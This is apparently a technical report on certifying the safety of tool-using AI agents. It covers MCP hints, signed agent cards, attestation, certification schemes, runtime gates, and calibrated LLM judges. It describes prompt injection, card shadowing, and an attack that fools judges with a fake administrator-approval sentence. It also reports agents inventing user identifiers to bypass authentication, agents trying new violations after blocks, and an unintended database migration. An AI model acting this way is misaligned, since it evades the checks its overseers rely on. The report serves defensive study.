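A distrustful host can still use self-descriptions asymmetrically, letting them withdraw permissions but never grant them, as with a language model's hazard analysis. It takes a declaration of danger as binding and gives no weight to a declaration of harmlessness. If p means that the host's own rules permit a call without asking the user, and d that the server has declared the tool dangerous, the host proceeds without asking only if

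p AND NOT d.

An operator then gains nothing by labeling a dangerous tool harmless, and labeling a harmless tool dangerous leads to an unnecessary question.

The rule helps only hosts that are less cautious than the specification's defaults. A host that follows those defaults already assumes that any tool without annotations is destructive, so a warning from an untrusted server gives it no reason to act differently. Most hosts are less cautious. Of the 41 hosts and development kits that Yao and colleagues examined, 32 have no approval step in their default setup, and in 39 a destructive hint made no difference.

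If these trusting hosts acted on warnings, they would ask for confirmation before running the estimated 20 percent of destructive tools that have only a warning. They would still run the 70 percent that have neither a warning nor a confirmation step. Most tools from dishonest operators would be in this larger group, since someone who wants a tool to run unnoticed will not attach a warning to it.

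Yao and colleagues calculated that if every host asked the user for approval unless a tool was declared read-only or non-destructive, the share of pairs in which a destructive tool runs without enforced approval would fall from 60.7 to 5.4 percent for 25 end-user applications. But among tools that the search program had flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out not to be, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a question would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent. These figures assume that hosts believe declarations of harmlessness. A host that ignored those declarations would have to ask every time, and the employee would probably soon approve everything without reading it. A dishonest operator could encourage this by attaching warnings to many harmless tools.

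The asymmetry also depends on one answer always being the safe one. Trofimov and Novikov describe what can go wrong when an assistant sends a payment and the connection fails before a reply arrives. If the assistant tries again, it may pay twice. If it assumes the payment went through, the supplier may never get the money. If it requests a refund, it may get one for a payment that never happened. Not repeating the call is the cautious choice here, and it is what the default for `idempotentHint` suggests. But if the lost call was meant to cancel a hotel room on the last day of free cancellation, not repeating it could cost the full price. Stopping to ask the employee, which is the cautious response to a destructive tool, could cost just as much if the employee is away.

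Trofimov and Novikov point out that a host would need other information to resolve such cases, for example an identification number that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request, or a way to check whether the first attempt succeeded. An individual tool can offer either, but it can't declare this through the four hints.

The rule also doesn't help when a danger has no label, as with the payment tool that truthfully declares itself non-destructive. An agent card gives the host no warning to believe unless the operator happens to write one in the description and the host has a language model that recognises it.

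### Risk in a whole session

Even if every hint were accurate, the hints would not show how dangerous a host's tools are together. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 euros and a hotel for 700 euros at the same time. Both bookings succeed, exceeding the budget by 100 euros. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller has a flight and no hotel. No annotation on either booking tool could have prevented this, because the budget limits the total price of the two bookings.

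Data leaks also depend on which tools are combined. A tool that reads the calendar cannot send anything outside the company by itself, and an email tool by itself has nothing confidential to send, but a session with both can leak a calendar entry. This is particularly true if the model also reads text from strangers (the programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of all three the lethal trifecta). Model Context Protocol therefore describes risk as a property of the session. Users routinely combine servers from different providers, and none of the providers knows what else is connected.

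The host does have this information, so it could apply a rule to the whole session, such as "after a tool has read confidential data, ask before anything leaves the company", but it cannot derive this rule from the present hints. A calendar tool and a tool that converts kilometres to miles have the same hints because both are read-only and closed-world, yet only the calendar contains confidential data. Dumbris notes a related weakness in `openWorldHint`, which does not distinguish taking in untrusted text from sending data out. A web search and an email tool both count as open-world. If the host blocked all open-world tools after the calendar was read, the assistant could not look up train times or email the supplier.

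When a tractor pulls a baler, the baler's manufacturer by convention analyses the whole combination. In an MCP session, the host's developer is the obvious candidate for this role, but can only write general rules in advance, and those rules do not cover the tools that the travel agent uses.

### Proposals for richer annotations

Several proposals would expand the vocabulary. Changes to MCP go through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), and in March 2026 Model Context Protocol counted five on annotations or closely related topics. People at GitHub and OpenAI wrote the most ambitious one, SEP-1913 on trust and sensitivity, after running into gaps when using MCP in their own products. Dumbris also mentions ideas for separately labeling tools that handle sensitive data, tools that can send data out, and tools whose effects are reversible.

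SEP-1913 would label a tool's responses as well as the tool itself, with rules for how the labels accumulate. As Dumbris summarises it, a session's sensitivity can rise but never fall, and a yes-or-no label applies to the session as soon as one response has it. If the calendar returned an entry labelled as confidential, the session would remain confidential from then on, and the host could ask before the model sent an email. This would let hosts reason about combinations of tools. But if a host treats unlabelled responses as harmless, a single server that fails to label sensitive responses could keep the whole session's sensitivity too low.

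A tool's label currently has to cover every call, so a tool that can both read and delete files must declare itself destructive even for calls that only read. Under the proposal SEP-1862, the host would first send the server the planned inputs and receive annotations for that particular call. This would bring hints a little closer to conditional guarantees, but the host would have to rely on the server's answer.

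Yao and colleagues suggest that hosts also declare to servers that they obtain human approval. At present, the developers of each side can assume that the other side asks for it. The developers of one server for map software turned off its confirmation step by default because they assumed that hosts check destructive calls, but most of the hosts in the study do not. In a ConSert, human approval would be a demand on the host. The server would guarantee safe deletion only to a host that guarantees approval, and would otherwise refuse to delete anything.

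Progress on the SEPs has been slow. Model Context Protocol's April 2026 charter for an interest group on tool annotations lists SEP-1913, SEP-1862 and two others as drafts. The group can only make recommendations, and it has not decided whether annotations should change between calls or apply to responses. In late November, Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals contained none of the four. Adopting them would improve the vocabulary, and SEP-1862 would add something like conditions. The server's developer would still supply the values, without an assessor or an integrity level.

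## Who vouches for a safety claim

If an industry did add guarantees to agent cards, the travel agent's card might contain the guarantee "payments for a task never exceed the client's limit". Before relying on it, the office assistant's host would need to know five things:

- whether anyone has altered the guarantee
- who made it
- whether the program now answering the host is the one it describes
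- whether a competent party examined it
- whether it is still true

With ConSerts, an assessor's certificate is meant to settle most of these questions at once. For agents, a separate technique addresses each question, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

### Signing an agent card

To sign an agent card under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the operator uses a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check the signature but not to produce one.

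A signature applies to an exact sequence of characters, but two programs may write the same card with its fields in a different order or with extra spaces. Both sides therefore first convert the card to a canonical form. They leave out any signatures and drop fields that hold only a default value, except required fields and those the operator set explicitly. They then sort the remaining fields alphabetically and delete unnecessary spaces. For example, the fragment

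`{"name": "Trip Desk", "description": "", "skills": []}`

becomes

`{"description":"","name":"Trip Desk","skills":[]}`

The remaining steps follow a general standard called JSON Web Signature (JSON is the text format of the card).

1. The operator's software writes a short header with the name of the signature algorithm and an identifier for the key. It may add a web address where clients can find the public key.
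2. It encodes the header and the canonical card, joins them with a full stop and signs the result with the private key.
3. It attaches the header and the signature to the card.
4. The host reads the header and gets the public key, either from the address given there or from its own store of trusted keys.
5. The host converts the card it received to canonical form and checks the signature against it.

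Ghumare mentions an attack called shadowing, in which a card copies a trusted one except for the web address where clients send their work. If an attacker changes the address in a signed card but leaves the signature alone, the signature no longer matches the card's canonical text and the check fails.

However, the attacker can also replace the signature by generating a key pair, signing the altered card and putting the address of their own public key in the header. If the host fetches the key from that address, the check succeeds but shows only that the card matches the attacker's key. To prevent this, the host must take keys from its own store or from a web domain that it already associates with the provider. Ghumare notes that even after a successful check, the client must decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

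Signing is also optional. The specification recommends, but does not require, that clients verify at least one signature before they trust a card. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on signing and verification separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. An operator's signature therefore has no effect on a client whose developer left verification off.

A card can carry several signatures, each with its own algorithm, so an operator can add a new algorithm before retiring an old one. This matters in practice now that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) have announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

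### Credentials and selective disclosure

A host that doesn't know the travel agent's operator has no trusted key for it, so a third party has to connect the two. A verifiable credential, like a driving licence, is a statement that an issuer signs about somebody, who then shows it to others. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) turns the agent card into such a credential. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document for internet standards, that expired in September 2026.

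In this scheme, a registry issues and signs the card. The card names the registry and includes the date of issue, an expiry date (a year later in the example) and the agent's public key. When the agent presents the card, it also proves that it holds the matching private key, which an impostor who has only copied the card cannot do.

The agent can also hide parts of the card, such as its list of skills. The registry adds a random value to the list and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. The random value prevents strangers from testing guesses about the skills against the hash. Only the hash goes into the signed card. The agent keeps the list and the random value and sends them to clients that are allowed to see them. The client recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the card.

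This would suit an operator that wants to prove one guarantee without publishing everything else about its agent. But the agent could also hide a restriction on a safety claim. If "valid only for payments below 200 euros" were a separate field, the travel agent could show the guarantee and withhold the limit. The host would see a hash but could not tell what it stood for. The issuer would have to tie each guarantee to its conditions so that an agent could only reveal them together.

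An issuer's signature also doesn't show how much the issuer checked. In Nandakumar and Jennings's scheme, the agent describes its own capabilities and skills when it registers. A host can verify which registry issued the card, but it needs to know that registry's practices to tell whether anyone tested the skills.

### Provenance and remote attestation

Even if the host has identified a company correctly, that company may be running a different program from the one an assessor examined. For software that the user's company runs itself, the host can check a provenance record, a signed statement from the build system that lists the source code version, the build steps and the hash of the finished file. Before starting an MCP server on the employee's computer, the host can hash the file and compare the result with the hashes in the record and the assessor's certificate. A match shows that the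 safety claim applies to that exact version, which a server's name or web address cannot show. A match does not show that the program is safe, because a dangerous program can have a complete and truthful provenance record.

*A2A Trust* (Trujillo, 2026), another Internet-Draft, proposes something similar for agents. A certificate authority signs agent templates, and each running agent must be traceable to a registered template. If any verification step fails, the system refuses the agent.

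The travel agent runs on another company's computers, so the host has no file to hash. The host could use remote attestation, in which the remote computer's hardware signs evidence of the software it has loaded. The host sends a random number so that the operator can't reply with an old report. A protected part of the computer hashes the software as it loads, and the chip uses a built-in key to sign that hash together with the random number. The host checks the signature using the chip manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the one the assessor approved.

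The signed report must also include the key for the encrypted connection to the host. Otherwise, the operator could pass the host's question to a computer running the approved software while another computer handled the booking.

How much attestation can reveal about a language model depends on where the model runs. If the operator runs the model in the protected environment, the hash can cover the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its standing instructions. The operator does not have to publish the weights, because the host only compares hashes. But if the travel agent's program calls another company's model, its attestation covers the program but not the model. The model company would also have to attest its own servers, and the travel agent would have to pass that evidence on.

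Attestation also covers the software only as it was loaded. If a hotel's web page contains a prompt injection, the model may act on it while the hash stays the same. And even if the host knows which weights are running, it still needs someone to have tested whether a model with those weights respects spending limits.

### Who certifies agents

For agents, the nearest commercial equivalent of the assessment behind a ConSert is probably AIUC-1, a certification scheme launched in 2025 by a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas, which address risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions. AIUC carries out the technical tests, while an auditor collects evidence and writes the report. Audits are yearly and technical retests are quarterly.

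The scheme has attracted established organisations. Schellman was the first auditor AIUC accredited, and BSI offers the audit of operational controls (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). According to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026), the American accountants' institute AICPA has partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. Certified products include a sales coaching platform (Cloud Security Alliance, *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, 2025) and a platform for financial operations (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026).

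An AIUC-1 certificate is therefore much better evidence than an agent card, because somebody other than the vendor has tested the agent. Zeltser's main concern is independence. AIUC writes the framework, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The vendor chooses its own auditor. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took money from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would bear losses from certified agents. This gives AIUC an incentive to test well, but an insurer can also profit from an agent that fails at a predictable rate if the premium is high enough. A safety assessor would still have to ask whether that rate was acceptable.

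AIUC itself favours independent review. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the international financial system, AIUC recommended that functionally independent people carry out the review and that its conclusion apply to a specific deployment. In the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads the firm, asks who audits the AI auditors. ISO/IEC (2025) partly answers this for one kind of certificate by setting requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO 42001. However, ISO 42001 concerns how an organisation manages AI, so a certified company could still offer an agent that nobody has tested for double bookings.

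The product-testing company UL also certifies AI products. Under its *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026), UL issues a certificate and an assessment report for a product that meets the requirements. If no criteria exist for a product, UL may develop its own. Writing its own criteria is understandable in a new field, but two UL-certified products may have met quite different requirements.

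None of this gives the office assistant's host what a ConSert would give the baler, which is a certificate that software can match in a fraction of a second. An audit report is written for people. Under AIUC-1, the vendor chooses which agent, tools and data flows the certification covers, so an MCP tool may not be covered. Zeltser advises buyers to find out what the audit covered, including the model versions, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. A purchasing department can do that before signing a contract, but a host that finds a travel agent in the middle of a job can do it only if the certifier also publishes the scope and results in a form that software can read.

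### Proofs that the receiver checks

For some claims, the sender can attach a formal proof, and a small program on the receiver's side checks every step. The receiver then does not need to trust an assessor. Finding a proof can be difficult, but checking one is mechanical, so it does not matter whether an expert, a language model or a dishonest competitor wrote the proof.

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, applies this idea to the software around a language model, using the proof checker Lean. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, and the software carries it out only if there is a proof that the action's preconditions hold. For the supplier visit, the precondition for a payment could be

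s + p ≤ 600,

where s is the amount already committed in euros and p is the new payment. If s = 210 and p = 340, the condition holds and the proof is trivial. If the assistant then tries to book the same hotel again, s is 550, the total would be 890, and no valid proof exists.

The receiver also has to look at what a proof assumes. Lean has a placeholder that can stand in for a missing step, and authors can declare additional axioms. Koomullil's check therefore lists everything a proof depends on and rejects placeholders. Of the 46 formal statements and definitions it audited, 17 depend on no axioms, and the other 29 depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and declared assumptions. Five of those assumptions are permanent because they rest on a model's or a person's judgement, for example about whether a passage supports a statement.

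In the payment example, the weak point is s. If the travel agent has accepted a cancellation fee that is missing from the host's records, the proof is correct but the trip can still exceed the budget.

Koomullil tested such preconditions with an agent that worked on files in an isolated environment. The checks blocked 67 percent of the unsafe actions introduced for the test, short of the 95 percent target but more than the 28 percent blocked by a list of forbidden patterns. They did not block any legitimate destructive actions. The checks missed attacks because the preconditions were incomplete, not because the proofs were wrong, and the log of missed attacks showed which preconditions needed extending.

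Koomullil also proposes an "assurance card" for each response. The card would record the scope, freshness and provenance of the evidence and give one of four verdicts, from fully certified to abstaining. The receiver's own policy would determine whether to accept the response. This resembles the ranked guarantees of a ConSert. In May 2026 the card was still only a specification.

The method suits actions that pass through the receiver's own software. The travel agent could send a proof that its plan costs no more than 550 euros, and the host could check it without trusting anyone. But the proof would not force the travel agent to follow the plan.

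### A new model behind the same card

Suppose an assessor has tested the travel agent and confirmed that it respects spending limits. A month later, the operator replaces the language model with a cheaper one but does not change the card. The new model sometimes applies the limit to the train and the hotel separately. The table shows what the host would find if it repeated each check.

| Check | Result after the replacement |
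| --- | --- |
| Signature on the card | Valid, because the card is the same |
| Operator's identity | Confirmed, because the operator and its key are the same |
| Provenance record of the travel agent's program | Unchanged if only the model was replaced |
| Attestation of the program alone | Unchanged if the model runs at another company |
| Attestation that includes the weights | Does not match the approved hash |
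| Assessor's certificate | Still in date |

Downloading the card again does not help either. The A2A specification recommends that clients keep a copy and periodically ask the server whether the card has changed. The server compares a tag derived from the card's version number or a hash of its content, and neither changes with the model unless the operator chooses to raise the version number. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists no required or optional field for the model's name, an expiry date or an assessor.

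Even the operator may not know about the change. If its program requests a model by a general name that always refers to the latest version, the model company can switch versions without the operator doing anything. Requesting a fixed version prevents this for as long as the company offers that version.

An expiry date limits how long an outdated claim can circulate, but the usual periods are long. UL's certificates are valid for three years. An operator that changed its model every two months could use 18 models in that time. AI CERTs reports that UL makes annual surveillance visits and can suspend a certificate when a product changes, but UL first has to learn of the change. With quarterly tests, as in AIUC-1, a model introduced the day after a test could run for about three months before the next one, handling roughly 18,000 bookings at 200 a day.

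An assessor who learns of a problem can revoke the certificate before it expires, usually by adding it to a public list. A host that downloads the list every hour would then accept the certificate for at most another hour. Or the assessor can issue certificates that last only a day and stop renewing them after finding a problem. In both cases, the host's developer has to decide what happens if the assessor's server is unreachable. In ConSerts, missing evidence counts as 0 and the guarantee lapses, so a failure of the server could stop every booking.

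The A2A specification forbids clients from using expired or revoked keys, but this rule concerns the signature. A signed claim can become false while the key remains secure. Revoking the key would also invalidate the signatures on any other cards the operator had signed with it.

Expiry and revocation both depend on somebody noticing the change. As with the calendar server, a ConSert could avoid this by making the tested version a condition of the guarantee:

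f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ AND x₂.

Here x₁ means that remote attestation confirms the running program and weights are the ones the assessor tested, and x₂ means that the certificate is in date and not revoked. When the operator replaces the model, x₁ becomes 0 and the guarantee lapses without anyone having to report the change. A harmless correction to the program would have the same effect, because any change produces a different hash. The operator could avoid a gap in the guarantee by having the new version assessed before introducing it, as a tractor manufacturer does, and adding its hash to the certificate.

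This works only if the attestation covers the model. If the model provider does not attest its servers, x₁ stays at 0 and the host has no guarantee from the start. The operator could instead sign a dated statement naming the model version it uses and promise to report any change. That would not prevent an unannounced replacement, but if the company later paid too much for a trip, it could prove what the operator had told it.

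## Which conditions can be checked at runtime

Every condition in a ConSert, such as whether the running program matches the tested one, must have a yes-or-no answer. Schneider and colleagues accept any runtime analysis with a Boolean result as runtime evidence. This excludes very little, because software can ask a language model almost any question and accept only "yes" or "no". But restricting the answer to yes or no does not make it reliable, and runtime evidence must be as trustworthy as the guarantee it supports.

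### Three groups of conditions

The conditions one might want for the office assistant fall into three groups.

| Group | Examples from the supplier visit | Possible check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts about the composition | The email server runs the approved version; the calendar password is read-only | Compare hashes, permissions and dates |
| Facts about actions | Payments total at most 600 euros; emails go only to the supplier; there is one booking per night | Compare each call with fixed limits and a record of earlier calls |
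| Properties of behaviour or meaning | The assistant follows instructions faithfully; no email discloses anything private | Ask a judge, or rely on earlier tests |

Software can check facts about the composition exactly, using the signatures, hashes and attestation described above. These facts rarely change, so the host can check them when programs connect and again when something changes. The host must check facts about actions on every call, and it can check only the calls that pass through it. Properties of behaviour or meaning usually have no exact check, so the host needs a judge, a fallible classifier (often a language model) that estimates whether an action or a text has some property.

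*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examines the written rules for a customer service agent, an in-car assistant and an agent that handles medical records. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74 percent, without a judge. Most needed only a simple comparison, such as checking whether the person cancelling a ticket owns it. Five required tracking the order of calls or the flow of information.

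The other 33 concerned the agent's tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. One rule forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could easily check a different rule, which blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". But a customer who writes "I want my money back" would not get compensation under that rule.

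The 74 percent figure for enforceable rules is probably too high for an assistant that finds its own partners. Of the 80 safety and security benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 68 stated no requirements or only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Five had checkable rules for the whole agent, and all five covered agents with a fixed job and a limited set of tools. Of the medical agent's 57 rules, which a language model wrote for the study, 34 (60 percent) were enforceable.

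### Rules that a gate can enforce

A gate, in the sense used for agents, is a check that allows or blocks a proposed action before it takes effect (the AND and OR gates inside a ConSert are something else). Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a gate can enforce, using an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three policies:

- P1: never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
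- P2: never transfer more than a cap c to any one recipient in a day.
- P3: after the user revokes access, send nothing more.

P2 and P3 concern facts about actions. P2 needs a running total like the one for the 600-euro budget above, but kept separately for each recipient and day, so the gate also needs a trusted clock. P3 needs only one flag. Software can check part of P1 exactly by comparing an address with a list, but a judge has to decide whether the text contains personal data.

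An exact rule covers only what it specifies. With a cap of 400 euros, P2 would still allow the assistant to pay 400 to the hotel and another 400 to the railway, so the trip budget needs a separate limit on the total paid to all recipients.

Ray requires that a gate never let a violation through and never interfere with a sequence of actions that complies with the policy. Ray proves that a gate can do both only if every violation shows in a finite history and the gate can tell from its records and the available checks when that has happened. Rushby made a similar point about what monitors can detect, rather than what gates can prevent.

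"Every payment is eventually confirmed" fails this test. When the assistant proposes a payment, the gate has to decide at once. If it blocks the payment, it may be stopping one that would have been confirmed. If it allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the money is gone, but at no point was the rule definitely broken, because the confirmation could still have arrived. Software that held the payment back until the confirmation came could enforce the rule, but that wouldn't work here because a hotel can't confirm a payment it hasn't received.

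With a deadline, the violation can be detected but not prevented, because a gate can block calls but cannot keep the deadline from passing. A more useful substitute is the rule "no second payment until the first is confirmed", because breaking it takes an action that the gate can block. The first payment may still go unconfirmed, but the loss is limited to that payment.

Ray also considers whether engineers can analyse a set of rules before using it. If the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up, no algorithm can always determine whether the rules would ever block anything. The question is decidable for a restricted class of rules, in which counters only go up and software compares each with a fixed limit. Spending caps, quotas and revocation fit this class, but a refund cannot restore the budget because the counters cannot go down.

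Exact checks need not make an agent less useful. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, agents that received the enforceable rules only as instructions broke them in 20 to 78 percent of tasks. Enforcing the rules in code eliminated these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains a similar gain from small checks on tool inputs and database contents. A forbidden change can silently corrupt the data and stop the agent from finishing the job, but if a check blocks the change, the agent can still recover.

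Even an exact check can approve the wrong action if the records it reads are false. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies temporal logic to sequences of tool calls and finds that the more discriminating rules depend on content that an attacker can write. For example, if a rule permits payment to any account named in an earlier invoice, an attacker can satisfy it with a forged invoice.

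### False blocks and misses

A judge typically gives each proposed action a risk score, and the gate blocks actions that score at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses (violations that get through) but increases false blocks (harmless actions that the gate stops).

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a judge of this kind. Anthropic introduced it as a middle ground between reviewing every action by hand and having no guardrails. Anthropic's internal incident log included an attempt to migrate a production database when the user had not intended it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the judge now examines each tool call by default on several plans.

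gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's error rates for the judge. The first stage blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary calls and missed 6.6 percent of the overeager ones. The complete system, which clears most of the false alarms, blocked only 0.4 percent but missed 17 percent. Applied to 10,000 harmless and 100 harmful calls, these rates give the following numbers.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Harmful calls missed |
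| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage only | 850 | about 7 |
| Complete system | 40 | 17 |

The 17 percent comes from 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The complete system is probably an improvement for a programmer who would otherwise approve everything without reading it, but if a safety certificate used it as a condition, it would be wrong in about one in six of the cases that matter.

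Ray shows that the information available for a single decision limits how good the trade-off can be. Combining judges that use the same information cannot beat that limit, but adding information can. To test this, Ray built 123 pairs of cases with the same tool call and the same text, which differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge that sees only the call cannot tell the two cases apart. When the judges also saw the context, one with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised case a higher risk score in 116 pairs, while one with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 and scored the other 108 as ties.

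A judge's error rates also depend on the kind of violation. Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier for harmful content, missed 15 percent of the violations in Ray's own collection of tool calls. It missed 46 percent on instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in an agent's data. Its share of false blocks was nearly the same on both.

### What calibration certifies

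Conformal calibration chooses the threshold so that the miss rate has a proven limit, without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. For instance, engineers with 99 examples of real violations could use it to limit the miss rate to 5 percent.

1. The judge scores all 99 examples.
2. Software sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
3. It takes the fifth-lowest score as the threshold, because (99 + 1) × 0.05 = 5.
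4. The gate blocks every action that scores at least this much.

If a new violation is exchangeable with the examples, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs. The gate misses the violation only if its score falls in one of the lowest five positions, so the probability of a miss is at most 5 percent. This probability is an average over possible sets of examples, so a particular set can give a threshold that misses more than 5 percent of violations.

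The calculation limits how many violations are missed, but not how many harmless requests are blocked. With too few examples, the only threshold that meets the target blocks everything. In Ray's main test, 23 judges scored 35 violations and 97 harmless requests from AgentDojo, and about half the violations were available for each calibration. With 18 examples and a 5 percent target, (18 + 1) × 0.05 is less than 1, so none of the scores could serve as the threshold and all 23 judges had to block everything. At a 10 percent target, one of the better judges, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, missed about 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of the harmless requests.

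Longer tasks need more calibration data. To keep the risk for a 20-step task at 5 percent, the simplest method allows 0.25 percent per step, which requires at least 399 examples. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating on whole tasks, but then the tasks have to be exchangeable.

Some judges give a verdict without a score, so there is no threshold to set. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, vary the judge's instructions instead. Software writes many versions, tests them on held-out attacks and keeps those whose miss rate is below a set limit with 90 percent confidence. On one dataset of injected instructions, the judge passed 58 percent of harmless inputs when the limit was 10 percent, and 86 percent when it was 30 percent. The miss rates in a separate test stayed within the limits. But even a 10 percent miss rate is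 high against a persistent attacker. If ten attempts each had an independent 10 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

An average can also hide the errors that matter most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) points out that attackers may influence the text of an email without doing much harm, but changing the recipient or the bank account is serious. Target fields like these make up about 12 percent of all fields in the paper's data. If all the errors fall on them, an overall limit of 1 percent permits errors in about 8 percent of targets. On one benchmark, a method with an overall limit of 10 percent kept total errors to 2.9 percent but let through every attacked target field.

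Rahman and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of field. With n examples, the lowest limit they can certify is 1/(n + 1). No calibration had more than 22 examples of credentials such as passwords, so they could not certify a limit below 4 percent for credentials alone.

### What happens after a block

When the gate blocks an agent's action, the agent usually tries something else. Ray describes two imaginary agents that behave identically without a gate, but after a block, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. No amount of data from runs without a gate can distinguish them, so such data cannot show how well the gate will work.

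Ray then ran a small agent on 949 AgentDojo tasks with injected instructions, once without a gate and once with each of two gates.

| Judge behind the gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 3 billion parameters, low threshold | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, higher threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

The stricter gate prevented most attacks, mainly by blocking most calls. No attack succeeded in the office tasks even without a gate, but the stricter gate still reduced their completion rate from 26.4 to 16.3 percent. The milder gate's effect was not statistically significant.

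In a second run of 389 tasks, matched one by one, 34 attacks that had succeeded without the stricter gate failed with it, but 5 that had failed without it succeeded. With the milder gate, 29 attacks newly failed and 22 newly succeeded. Blocking a call had apparently led the agent to take different steps, during which another attack worked.

Other studies found similar detours. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), a check intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94 percent of episodes, but the agents often failed to find a permitted alternative in their remaining turns. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that made up user identifiers to get past an authentication check. Much seems to depend on the guidance an agent gets after a block. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan that software verifies before the first tool call. The plan then guides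 the agent when the gate blocks an action. Task success was 1.7 times that of the best alternatives, with no violations of the specified policies.

Calibration examples collected without the gate may therefore not resemble what the agent proposes once the gate is in place. Engineers can rerun the agent behind the gate and recalibrate, but the new threshold may change the agent's behaviour again. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a method that adjusts itself during operation and controls long-run risk without assumptions about how the data are distributed. This suits a long series of small decisions but gives little protection against one large payment that nobody can reverse.

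### An attack on the judge's input

An attacker can leave a harmful action unchanged and alter only the text the judge reads about it. Ray added one short sentence to each of the 35 AgentDojo violations, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. For Gemma 2, it rose from 23 to 80 percent. The results for the other three judges, including two Claude models, were inconclusive.

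Suppose calibration limits the risk for a task of H steps to δ, and an attacker can raise the miss rate at any step by at most η. Ray's bound on the risk then becomes

min(1, δ + H·η).

With δ = 5 percent, H = 10 and η = 20 percentage points, the sum is 205 percent, so the certificate no longer rules anything out. Engineers could compensate by calibrating to a stricter target, but only if they had proved that η is below δ/H, here half a percentage point. Testing attacks cannot prove this, because an untested attack might be worse. The spending cap and the revocation rule are unaffected, because their checks don't use the text.

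*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends that a rejection by a mechanical check always override a judge's approval, and never the reverse. In a ConSert, the exact check and the judge would both feed into an AND gate, so a deceived judge could not override the exact check's rejection. If the guarantee also depends on meaning, as P1 does, it is still no more reliable than the judge.

A certificate should at least show whether software computed a condition's value or a judge guessed it. *GenOS* (2026) proposes a format for AI-generated code that marks each check as sound, as having a stated upper limit on false acceptances, or as unsupported. An equivalent entry in a ConSert would show this difference, which a bare 1 does not.

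### Certificates for any controller

Calibrating a judge limits its errors on a given kind of input. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) bounds the probability that an agent reaches an unsafe outcome at any point in a task. It uses a shield like those described earlier for machines, but calculates it from logs of past tasks.

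Engineers first choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the agent may write files" and "the user has confirmed". Each combination of answers is a state. The actions are types of tool call, plus HALT, which hands the task to a human. The shield lists the permitted actions for each state. If the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′ were known, software could calculate the risk step by step:

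Vₖ(s) = max over permitted a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Vₖ(s) is the highest probability of harm within the next k calls. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after HALT. Taking the maximum amounts to assuming that the agent always chooses the most dangerous permitted action. The result therefore holds for every agent behind the shield, including one with a new language model.

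The probabilities are unknown, so the software estimates them from logs and assumes the worst values compatible with the data. Suppose there are 100 combinations of state and action, each with two possible outcomes, and the required confidence is 95 percent. If a call ended well in all of 1,000 logged cases, the formula gives an upper bound of about 6.4 percent on the failure probability. Reducing that bound to 0.64 percent takes 100,000 cases.

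The certificate rests on several assumptions:

- The chosen facts and the action capture everything in the past that affects what happens next.
- Harm is permanent, and stopping is always possible and safe.
- The environment responds in the same way whichever agent makes the call.
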